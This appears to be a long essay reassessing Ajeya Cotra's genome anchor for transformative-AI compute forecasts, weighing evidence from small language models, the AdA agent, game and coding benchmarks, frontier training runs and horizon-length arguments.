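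Small models don't always benefit from reinforcement learning, even on short tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried it on the Ouro models with about 17,000 problems and saw no significant improvement. In one attempt, the number of loops used to write the answers didn't match the number used in training, which caused problems. Another attempt avoided the mismatch and ran normally, but it didn't help either. They suspected that models this small had little left to gain after extensive fine-tuning. The result comes from one unusual design, so it is weak evidence about small models in general.

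Longer tasks are also harder to learn from reward, because a network learns only if it sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds once in a million attempts and makes 16 attempts at each task, only about one task in 60,000 produces a success to learn from. More compute allows more attempts, but starting with a more capable network may take much less compute. Memory is another difficulty. Ouro's longest training passages had about 64,000 tokens, and a task of 5e8 tokens is some 8,000 times longer, so the model would have to keep notes or go on changing its parameters as it worked.

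Time is a smaller obstacle if the task takes place in a simulation. At 1,000 tokens a second, a network would complete five and a half subjective years in about six days. But the simulation would have to be realistic enough to teach skills that work outside it, and a task that depends on real customers or laboratory experiments can't go faster than the customers respond or the experiments finish.

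Of the three plans, training on more text has the least in common with the genome anchor, because it only adds very short data points, and Llama 3 8B already has more than enough of those. Looping resembles the literal interpretation, in which a compact network does a great deal of computing, but present models do five or six orders of magnitude less computing per parameter than that interpretation requires. Training on long tasks matches the anchor's long horizon. It is also the only one of the three plans that Cotra's preferred interpretation calls for, and that interpretation doesn't require the network to stay small.

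## What models trained on about 1e24 FLOP can do

Cotra's main evidence against the genome anchor was that nobody in 2020 had a small model that could learn an unfamiliar video game in minutes. She calculated, for a mouse-sized brain, that training such a model should have taken only 2.7e23 FLOP, or $2.25 million. Newer small models make it possible to check that argument again.

### The mouse calculation

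People usually need a few hours to play a new game well, and Cotra set the length of a data point at one hour. She assumed a tenth of a mouse brain's computing power would be enough. Mice evolved to survive and reproduce, whereas developers could train a model directly to learn.

She estimated that an ordinary network would need about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million, to reach the same skill, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on playing games. But many companies could afford $2.25 million.

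The low price depends on assuming one data point per parameter. Her own formula for data requirements gives 29 for a network of this size, which raises the total to 7.7e24 FLOP. At the 1e17 FLOP per dollar she used for the ordinary network, that costs about $77 million. If the formula is right, the lack of such a model in 2020 was much weaker evidence than she thought.

Companies have since spent this much compute on small models many times over. Llama 3 8B took 2.7 times as much compute as the mouse calculation allows, and Qwen3 8B took six times as much. Llama 3 8B is also close to the mouse model in other ways:

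| | Mouse calculation | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5e8 | 8e9 |
| FLOP per subjective second | 1e11 | 1.4e11 in training, 5e10 when running |
| Total experience, in subjective seconds | 2.7e12 | 5e12 |
| Length of a data point | 1 hour | a third of a second |
| Number of data points | 7.5e8 | 1.5e13 |
| Training FLOP | 2.7e23 | 7.2e23 |

The two models differ mainly in how often they get feedback. Cotra's objection would be much weaker if Llama 3 8B could learn unfamiliar games in minutes. The genome idea could still be right even if it can't, because nobody trained Llama 3 8B for that skill.

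### Learning from context

In the training Cotra had in mind, a model would play a new game for an hour and then get a reward for how well it had learned. Over hundreds of millions of games, this would favour models that try things out, remember what happened and change their play.

Next-token training encourages some of the same learning as a by-product. A model predicts the later pages of a long document better if it has picked up the names, definitions and rules on the early pages. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on passages of up to 8,192 tokens, or about 45 minutes of subjective time, not far short of Cotra's hour. But a few recent sentences are usually enough to predict the next token, so very little of the feedback depends on something the model read half an hour earlier. During this training, the model predicts only what people wrote and never chooses what to try next.

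Researchers call the resulting ability in-context learning, because the model learns from the text it is given while its parameters stay the same. GPT-3 could do this in 2020, but Cotra didn't think it met her test. The tasks were ones a person could do from the description alone, mostly in less than a minute. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in-context learning at first appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters, and the size needed has been shrinking since.

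Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters now learn well from a handful of examples. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave models worked maths problems to read before a new one. Three examples in the prompt helped as much as fine-tuning on 5,000. A person learning a game still benefits from the hundredth attempt, but Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models improved at first and then got worse as examples were added. Two models built for long texts, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, did much worse once the prompt held more than 900 examples.

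Hu and colleagues also tested whether models learn from games they have already played. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes played six text-based games against the 32-billion-parameter version, with or without records of up to three earlier games. The records made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse, and its win rate at checkers fell from 30 to 11 per cent. Results were mixed at 7 billion parameters. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models improved at most of the games, and the larger model's win rate at Stratego rose from 60 to 80 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 matches, so any single result could easily be luck, but the trend with size is fairly consistent.

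When given both written rules and advice from the opponent, Llama 3.1 8B won 45 per cent of its matches across eight games and Qwen3 8B won 49 per cent. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o won about three-quarters. Many of the games, such as checkers and tic-tac-toe, are common in training text, so these scores don't measure how well the models learn a game from scratch.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a better match for Cotra's test. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the controls, rules and goal by experimenting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes trials with about 500 members of the public. They attempted around nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes per game.

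Frontier models can now do this. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 100 per cent for its successor, GPT-6.2. Cheaper models score far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4 per cent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8 per cent, although the previous version, V4 Flash, already had 284 billion parameters.

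The closest evidence for small models comes from a contest in which the whole system must run on one graphics processor for nine hours without internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists scores on the contest's hidden games. The first-round winner used Qwen 3.6 27B and scored 1.2 out of 100, while another leading entry used Gemma 4 31B and scored 0.9. Both models are more than three times the size of Llama 3 8B.

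These scores make the models look worse at learning than they may be. For each level a player completes, the score is

(actions the median person needs ÷ actions the player needs)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as a person would score only 1 out of 100.

Some of the failures also come from how the game is presented to the model. Each screen is a grid of up to 64 by 64 coloured cells, which a program can pass to the model as a long list of numbers. When Banwait did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, it used 200 to 300 actions on an opening level without finishing. Given a picture of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write code it needed six. This was a single trial, but the contest results support the same conclusion. Banwait's first system scored at most 0.27. A later one,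 which used ordinary code to turn each screen into a list of objects and their relations, scored 16.5 with a model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Much of the improvement therefore came from a person's work on interpreting the screen.

Small models have done better on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles don't require exploration. A team called NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026); GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8 per cent. NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model can keep training on each new puzzle. In the version that *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes, a program makes 128 variants of the puzzle's examples by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours, and the model trains on these before it answers. It learns the new task quickly, but does so by changing its parameters, which is more like the changes in an animal's synapses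 than like reading a prompt.

### A small model trained to adapt

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes training closer to the kind Cotra described. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, by reinforcement learning in XLand, a simulated 3D world with billions of different tasks. The single-player version of AdA has 353 million parameters, about half as many as the mouse model.

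Each task has its own rules, some hidden. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might make both disappear and produce new objects, one of which the agent needs. An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. In training, AdA had one to six attempts at each task. Its parameters changed only between tasks, so it had to learn from earlier attempts to do better on later ones.

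The researchers then gave AdA and a group of people 30 new tasks, with up to 13 attempts at each. Both improved at about the same pace. AdA typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. It failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. It solved others that people couldn't, probably because the controls were difficult. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of this line of research, points out that there were also tasks neither could solve.

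AdA was also cheap. It trained for 100 billion steps, and at 7.5 steps per second that is about 420 years of play, compared with 86,000 years in the mouse calculation. The rule of thumb for language models gives:

6 × 3.53e8 × 1e11 ≈ 2e20 FLOP

That is less than a thousandth of 2.7e23. The rule is crude for a network that processes images, and it leaves out the smaller model that guided AdA early in training. But even if the true figure were 100 times higher, it would still be within Cotra's budget.

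Two and a half years after her report, a model of less than genome size was learning new tasks in minutes, which removes part of her objection. However, every task took place in the same world, with the same body and controls and a goal in a format AdA already knew. A person can pick up a game that shares none of these with the last one they played. AdA's training also used data points of at most four minutes, so it is evidence that short horizons are enough for narrow adaptation, but it doesn't show how much hour-long training would achieve. Low variety may be one obstacle. The researchers found that larger networks adapted better but gained less when the training tasks were too simple.

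### Mathematics, code and longer tasks

Small language models are much better at skills that are common in their training than at learning new games. These are results for models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, in per cent:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 20.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 | – | – | 89.2 |
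| HMMT, November 2025 (competition maths) | – | – | – | 76.8 | 82.9 | – |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 65.6 | 80.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 42.4 | 43.4 | 58.6 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 4 | 3 | 8 | – | – | 36 |

The Gemma figures come from *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). E2B has 5 billion parameters and E4B has 8 billion, but Google calls them models of 2.3 and 4.5 billion because the rest are in lookup tables. The science scores for Qwen3.5 come from the model card by Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. The maths and programming scores come from a copy of the same table published by Mirai, which released a compressed version of the 9-billion-parameter model. If Alibaba trained the original 9-billion-parameter model on as much text as Qwen3, the training took about 1.9e24 FLOP.

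Qwen3.5 9B scores slightly higher on the science questions than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 13 times as many parameters. It scores much lower in programming, at 66 per cent against GPT-OSS-120B's 83.

Results on tasks with many steps vary by task. In TAU2-Bench, a model plays a customer-service agent who must follow a company's rules and use its software. Qwen3.5 4B and 9B both score about 80 per cent. Gemma 4 E4B scores 67 per cent on the shop version but only 18 per cent on the telephone-company version. Terminal Bench Hard is much more difficult for small models. E4B scores 8 per cent on it, while GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scores 27 per cent on its low reasoning setting.

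Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines many such results into one score. Qwen3.5 9B scored 32 in March 2026, when the leading models scored 57, according to the company's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). Small models have improved since then. The company's newer ranking, *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, uses a different scale. The 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon has 263 points, Gemma 4 31B has 254, and the best model with 4 to 40 billion parameters has 306.

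A model with few parameters can still use a lot of compute when it runs. Qwen3.5 9B generated more than 230 million tokens to complete the company's tests, while Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 4.1e18 FLOP for the 9B model and 5.3e18 for the 27B model. The 27B model scored 42, 10 points more than the 9B model.

### Facts

Extra reasoning does little for factual recall. On AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge that also penalises made-up answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, though their overall scores were the same. Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter model from the same generation scored −30. Artificial Analysis concludes that models the size of Qwen3.5 27B can't close the gap by reasoning for longer.

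*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on their recall of facts. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. For models of the same size, the measured gain over time was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero.

This fits the experiments on storage capacity and on looped networks, in which better use of the parameters improved reasoning without increasing the number of facts the networks could store. It also limits what a genome-sized model can do on its own. A virtual worker could look up many facts, but it would have to know enough to search for the right ones.

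### How fast small models have improved

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures progress at a fixed size with a quantity called capability density:

density = parameters a reference model would need for the same performance ÷ actual parameters

An 8-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density over time, using 29 open models, and found that density doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a doubling time of 3.5 months for reasoning benchmarks, or a factor of about 11 a year.

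The Gemma models provide a rough check. Google says that Gemma 4 E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, which came out about a year earlier. If we count E2B as 2.3 billion parameters, the size needed for this performance fell by a factor of 12, halving every three to four months. If we count all 5 billion of its parameters, the size halved about every five months.

Part of this gain comes from reasoning before answering, which Gemma 3 didn't do. Artificial Analysis scores Gemma 3 at 10 and Gemma 4 31B at 39, or 32 with reasoning switched off, so about three-quarters of the 31B model's gain remains without reasoning.

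The very smallest models have gained much less:

| Qwen3 model | Score | Qwen3.5 model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 6.5 | 0.8B | 9 |
| 1.7B | 13 | 2B | 16 |
| 4B (July 2025 version) | 18 | 4B | 27 |
| 8B (vision version) | 17 | 9B | 32 |

The 0.8-billion-parameter model, which is almost exactly the size Cotra took from the genome, improved by only 2.5 points. A single doubling time for models of every size does not show that improvement varies with size.

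Density is also a poor guide to compute. A developer can raise it by training on more text without enlarging the network, as Alibaba did when it used more than twice as many tokens for Qwen3 8B as Meta used for Llama 3 8B. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that its measure is relative and depends on common benchmarks, because nobody can yet measure a model's ability in absolute terms. A trend in benchmark scores can therefore overstate progress on work that the benchmarks don't cover, and the results for factual recall contradict the trend.

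### How much comes from larger teachers

Some of the improvement comes from larger models, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. Alibaba used distillation for Qwen3's small models. Google also used it for Gemma 3, during pre-training, and describes its method for Gemma 4 as similar. Llama 3 8B came out before Meta's largest Llama 3 model had finished training, so progress up to that point can't have depended on distilling that larger model.

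A small model can also outscore an older teacher model. Qwen3.5 9B scores 32 on the same index, compared with 20 for the original Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the two models that taught Qwen3 8B. But by then Alibaba had a stronger large model, with a score of 45, so the comparison doesn't show how well the small model would have done without help from a larger one.

A teacher also doesn't have to be larger than its student. In one of the *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* experiments, a network with 23 million Transformer parameters learned partly from an identical network trained before it. The student did better than the teacher, even when the teacher had as much training experience as the two networks combined. The researchers suggest that a fresh start helps a network avoid bad habits from early training.

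How much a student model learns also depends on its size. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B teach maths to smaller models, which could ask one question about each solution. The 32-billion-parameter student improved by 26 per cent on one set of problems and 24 per cent on another. The 1.5-billion-parameter student, the closest in size to a genome, learned less overall. It improved by 5 per cent on GSM8K and 3.5 per cent on questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test.

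## Does the gap refute the estimate?

Cotra's estimate is about nine and a half orders of magnitude higher than the training compute of 8-billion-parameter models. A critic can argue that this gap refutes the estimate, or that it is evidence that some of the inputs were too high. A defender can answer that these small models aren't transformative, which is what the genome anchor implies.

### The simple refutation

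The simplest argument goes like this:

1. According to the genome anchor, training a genome-sized network takes 3e33 FLOP.
2. Companies have trained genome-sized networks with about 1e24 FLOP.
3. The estimate is therefore about three billion times too high.

Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a transformative model, one that would make the world economy double every two and a half years. Companies have trained genome-sized networks, but no 8-billion-parameter model has had that effect. To refute her estimate with these networks, a critic would have to show that 1e24 FLOP was enough to train a transformative model. A training run that falls short of that goal gives only a lower limit on the compute required.

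Networks of this size that took little compute to train already existed when Cotra was writing. GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 774 million parameters, about 3 per cent more than the genome anchor's central figure. Even training it on as much text as GPT-3 was trained on would have taken only 1.4e21 FLOP. If the simple refutation worked, the estimate would already have been wrong by a factor of two trillion when it was published.

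Cotra knew about networks like these. Her report mentions TabNine, a program that completes programmers' code using a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion parameters. It also mentions Microsoft's GPT-C, which does the same job with about 370 million. She thought such models were already a little useful for routine coding.

She also considered what companies could already afford. DeepMind's AlphaStar, the most compute-intensive training run of 2019, took about 1e23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. She reasoned that if this much compute, or even a few orders of magnitude more, were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least a model with a massive economic impact.

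She therefore set the probability that less than 1e23 FLOP would be enough to about zero under every hypothesis. Between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP she applied a discount that shrank steadily with the logarithm of the compute, and above 1e27 she applied none. At 1e24 FLOP, roughly the training compute of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, this leaves about a quarter of the original probability. The adjustment removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 per cent of the short-horizon network's, but less than 5 per cent of the genome anchor's.

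The genome anchor lost so little because it had assigned very little probability to such small amounts of compute. Even before the discount, it gave a probability of more than 90 per cent that 1e24 FLOP would not be enough. On Cotra's preferred interpretation, in which the genome limits only how much slow feedback a model needs, the transformative model doesn't have to be genome-sized, so the compute needed to train small networks has no direct bearing on the estimate.

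### A better argument against the inputs

A critic can repair the argument by looking at what cheap training has achieved:

1. Cotra assumed brain-scale computing (F, about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second) and feedback that takes years (H, the horizon) because she thought a transformative model would need abilities that depend on them.
2. Models with far less computing and much quicker feedback have acquired those abilities.
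3. At least one of the two inputs was therefore too high, and the estimate should come down.

This version describes the anchor correctly, so its success depends on which abilities the models have acquired. Cotra expected models from short-horizon training to automate more than 5 per cent of economically valuable work, or at least make that work much more efficient. Her examples included customer service, personal assistance, research assistance and repetitive factory work.

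Her plan for a customer-service model was to train it on general text, fine-tune it on call transcripts, and improve it with reinforcement learning based on people's ratings, which is close to what developers now do. She thought the effective horizon would be shorter than an average call, because much of the training would go into learning to write sensible English. But she thought the ability to learn a complex new skill efficiently might need years of feedback.

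Small models do best on the work that Cotra expected from short horizons. They are good at competition maths and fairly good at some customer-service tests, but poor at unfamiliar games and long command-line tasks. DeepMind's AdA learned new tasks in minutes, but only within one simulated world. Small models therefore give the repaired argument little support on H.

They don't settle much about F either. By Cotra's conversion, Llama 3 8B does about a twentieth as much computing as a mouse's brain, yet it can write working code. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. But mice evolved to survive, and nobody knows how well they would program if people had bred them for it. Cotra used this comparison in 2022 to explain why her framework implied little about the near future.

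### The largest training runs

Frontier models are a better test because they have much broader abilities. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The first model in its data to pass 1e26 FLOP was Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

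Not all leading models use that much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, the figure includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's.

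| Training run | Training FLOP | How many times larger 3e33 is |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.7e24 | 1.7 billion |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 1e26 | over 30 million |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5e26 | 20 million |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 6 million |

Epoch AI labels the figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and McCandlish's remark suggests that outside estimates like this one may be too high.

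Better algorithms narrow the gap further. If efficiency has tripled each year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 methods, and the remaining gap is a factor of about 25,000. If efficiency has instead doubled each year, the factor is about 190,000, and if it has grown sixfold each year, the factor is about 800. Grok 4 isn't transformative, so on the tripling assumption a transformative model would probably need more than 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That figure is well above the lifetime anchor's median, which was about 1e27 FLOP before Cotra's discount for affordable compute, but below the medians of all the other hypotheses.

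These models also do far less computing per subjective second than Cotra assumed. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who has written a series of estimates of frontier models' size, guessed that some recent Claude Opus models have about 450 billion active parameters. At three tokens per subjective second, running such a model takes

2 × 4.5e11 × 3 = 2.7e12 FLOP per subjective second

This is about as much as three mouse brains, and 1/3,700 of Cotra's central figure. Reasoning before answering can raise the effective amount greatly, because the model may write thousands of tokens while considering a single sentence. But if models like this became transformative without a large increase in computing, F would prove much too high.

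Cotra's estimate would match the scale of Grok 4's training if F × H were 6 million times smaller and the number of data points stayed the same. Replacing F with 2.7e12 would account for a factor of 3,700. The horizon would then have to fall by a factor of about 1,600, from five and a half years to about 30 hours. To account for the rest of the gap, critics would therefore only have to show that transformative models need feedback over about a day rather than years, not that they can do without long feedback altogether.

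### Task lengths

The length of the tasks that models can do gives some evidence about horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, according to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a March 2026 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. At 80 per cent reliability, the length rose from 38 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

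Models can do far longer tasks when the results are easy and cheap to check. For software tasks of this kind that don't need new ideas, Redwood Research estimated that the length of task models can complete with 50 per cent reliability is somewhere between a month and several years of human work. At 90 per cent reliability, the length was much shorter, probably hours or days. In a Redwood test, a model received an hour or two's worth of written guidance for two projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. On each, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor.

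*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares METR's results with Cotra's horizons. It argues that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so if a horizon of seconds were enough, transformative AI would be here. It also doubts that a horizon of years is necessary, because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces. AI companies complete long projects even though their average employee may not stay for more than a year.

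But the horizon in Cotra's formula concerns feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a model can do. A model that learned entirely from quick feedback might still be able to do a month-long task, so success on such tasks doesn't show that training needed month-long feedback. Likewise, models' ability to do tasks lasting seconds doesn't rule out the short-horizon hypothesis, which has a median of 1e31 FLOP. No training run has come near that figure.

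Long tasks count against the genome anchor for a different reason. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and its developer uses 1e26 FLOP only on episodes of five and a half subjective years. Each episode contains about 5e8 tokens, and generating them and training on them takes about 4e20 FLOP. That is enough compute for 250,000 episodes, whereas the genome anchor requires 1.7 billion. Today's models therefore can't have acquired whatever ability they have to work on long projects from anything like the number of years-long episodes that Cotra assumed.

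It is less clear that the models have the abilities those lessons were supposed to teach. In the Redwood Research tests, they often made bad choices about what to work on, stopped too early or mistook poor work for good. On a hard AI research task, a model made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas. This kind of judgment has improved more slowly than other skills. People also seem to learn it from the results of long projects, so the pattern fits Cotra's idea that slow feedback matters.

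A different explanation is that models need to be able to check their own work as they go. A model that can write and run tests can keep finding and correcting its mistakes, so a few bad decisions do little harm. Redwood Research compares tasks where this is possible with ones that developers can check during training but the model can't easily check itself. The difference in performance between these two kinds of task seems much larger than the difference between the second kind and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If slow feedback in training were the main obstacle, ease of checking during training should matter more than it seems to.

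### Cotra's update towards short horizons

Cotra herself moved towards short horizons in 2022, when she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent. The most important reason was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough for transformative AI, because the resulting systems could quickly develop others that automate the rest of science.

AI research also seemed easier to learn from quick feedback. Developers have huge amounts of code to train on, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. A paper about a biology experiment leaves out much more of the reasoning. Cotra therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that developers could simply scale up language models to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one subjective second instead of the original 32. She still expected some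 reinforcement learning, but with far less data than the initial training.

Cotra had decided that the first transformative models might not need the ability to learn long, complex skills. She had not changed her mind about how much compute it would take to train that ability, and wrote that she had seen little evidence that anyone could do it with less than she had thought. The genome anchor's estimate could therefore still be right for a model that learns as efficiently as a person, yet far too high for the first model to transform the economy.

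She also said it would be evidence of efficient learning if a model trained on many video games could then play a new one decently after a few hours. Frontier models now come close to this, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 show.

This success is roughly what Cotra's formula predicted. She had estimated that an ordinary network could learn games this way after about 2e25 FLOP of training with a horizon of one hour. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6 Astra's training compute, but Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, which would put it well above that level. The success doesn't show whether learning a profession takes feedback over years.

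Recent data from Anthropic supports the view that quick feedback can improve models a lot. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) reports the company's pre-training losses since its early models. Pre-training gives feedback on every token, and the loss has continued to fall. An unreleased model from November had a much lower loss than earlier ones and was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, according to 机器之心. Reinforcement learning also contributed to its abilities, so the loss can't account for all of the improvement.

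### Does the horizon determine the compute?

Both sides of this debate usually accept that a longer horizon means proportionally more compute. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* considers whether this is true. This matters because horizons can differ by up to eight orders of magnitude, from less than a second for feedback on balancing a pole to years for feedback on decisions about running a company.

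Theory gives good reason to expect training on longer horizons to take more compute. In reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a long task is only a noisy indication of which actions helped. The noise grows with the length of the task, and averaging it out takes proportionally more attempts.

The main objection is that developers can do most of the training on related skills or easier versions of a task. Someone learning to run a company also gets much of the relevant feedback within hours or days. The post suggests dividing training into phases and estimating the compute for each phase from its own horizon. For a language model, one phase would be next-token prediction and another would be reinforcement learning, which has a longer horizon. Nobody has shown that this works, but it resembles Cotra's preferred interpretation of the genome anchor, in which only a small share of the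 data points are long.

The post concludes that forecasters should perhaps lean towards shorter horizons, because developers have repeatedly turned long tasks into short learning problems. Progress on long software projects since then supports this. A horizon of several years now looks much too long for work that a model can check as it goes, but it remains possible for work that depends on judgment and slow results.

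### The defence

Someone who favours the genome anchor can use the small models as evidence for it:

1. If the genome anchor is right, a network trained on 1e24 FLOP should fall far short of being transformative.
2. Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and similar models do fall far short.
3. The evidence therefore supports the genome anchor.

The first two statements are true, but they barely support the conclusion, because almost every other hypothesis also predicts that the small models would fail. Suppose someone gives the genome anchor a 10 per cent probability, and thinks the small models were 99 per cent likely to fail if the anchor is right and 95 per cent likely if it is wrong. Seeing them fail should raise that person's probability only to 10.4 per cent.

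The models may have failed to become transformative because they have too few parameters. Cotra expected an ordinary transformative network to have about 3e14 parameters, 37,500 times as many as Llama 3 8B. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter network might never become transformative, however long it was trained, and the fitted formulas for language-model loss suggest that extra text would help it very little. If so, training the models with less than 3e33 FLOP would not explain their failure.

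The models also do too little computing per subjective second and get almost none of their feedback from long tasks. They differ from the genome anchor's model in all these ways at once, so their failure can't show which difference matters. If the literal interpretation is right, a compact network would also need a design that nobody has invented, so training an ordinary network of the same size wouldn't test that interpretation.

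The defence has another weakness if people apply it to every new model. As long as no model is transformative, they can count each new one as a success for the genome anchor. Small models can seriously weaken the hypothesis only by doing something it implies they can't, and Cotra didn't say what a model with a billionth of the required compute should be able to do.

### Does the genome correspond to trained parameters?

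Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, objected to the comparison behind the genome anchor. He argued that a network's trained parameters are more like synapses, which change with experience, than like the genome. In his view, the genome is closer to the hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate.

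| In biology | Counterpart in the genome anchor | Counterpart according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Parameters that training adjusts | Hyperparameters |
| One lifetime of learning | One episode within training | One complete training run |
| An adult's synapses | What the model has learned while running | Trained parameters |
| Many lifetimes | One complete training run | A series of training runs |

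The difference has a large effect on the estimate. Developers choose hyperparameters by reasoning about them, testing them on small networks and extrapolating, rather than by doing billions of training runs. Byrnes noted that OpenAI seems to have trained the full-sized GPT-3 only once, and he guessed that finding good hyperparameters for a brain-like learner would take 10 to 100 full runs. By Cotra's figures, a brain does about 1e24 FLOP by age 32, so those runs would take 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP in total, or 1e26 to 1e27 with her tenfold allowance for less efficient designs.

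On this view, Llama 3 8B's parameters should be compared with the brain's synapses, not with the genome. The model has 8 billion parameters and the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, so the model is about 12,000 to 125,000 times too small. The gap in training compute would then not be evidence about the genome.

One commenter replied that much depends on whether researchers can find shortcuts or have to search as blindly as evolution did. This is also the point on which Byrnes and Cotra disagree most. For his estimate, Byrnes assumes that people can design a learning method about as good as the brain's, with only a few settings left to adjust. Cotra doubted that they could do this by hand, so she assumed that they would need a large training run to find the method. Several companies have now used more than 1e26 FLOP in a single run without producing a transformative model. This suggests that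 if Byrnes is right about the compute, the learning method is still missing. Byrnes thinks that the brain's algorithms are rather different from those in current machine learning.

Modern AI development fits his analogy better in one respect, because researchers make most of the decisions about how a network learns and use a lot of compute on experiments. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would increase its spending on research and development compute from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at Meta's best reported speed, $9 billion pays for about 6.5e27 FLOP. That is more than ten times Grok 4's training compute, but about 1/460,000 of the genome anchor's estimate.

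The objection also applies to Cotra's preferred interpretation. If evolution used slow feedback mainly to design a good learning method, researchers may be able to replace much of that feedback with reasoning and small experiments. The number of years-long data points needed could then be far below 1.7 billion, whatever the size of the genome.

### How much weight forecasters gave it

Few forecasters relied heavily on the genome anchor. Cotra herself gave it a weight of 10 per cent. Marius Hobbhahn, who later headed the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gave it 1 per cent in each of the three sets of estimates he produced with her model in 2022. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, said he ignored it completely. He also put little weight on the lifetime and evolution anchors, because he thought the structure of the neural-network hypotheses was more likely to give the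 right answer.

These are the weights in Cotra's report and in two of Hobbhahn's versions, in per cent:

| Hypothesis | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| Genome anchor | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30 | 35 | 20 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15 | 17 | 10 |
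| Evolution anchor | 10 | 3 | 3 |

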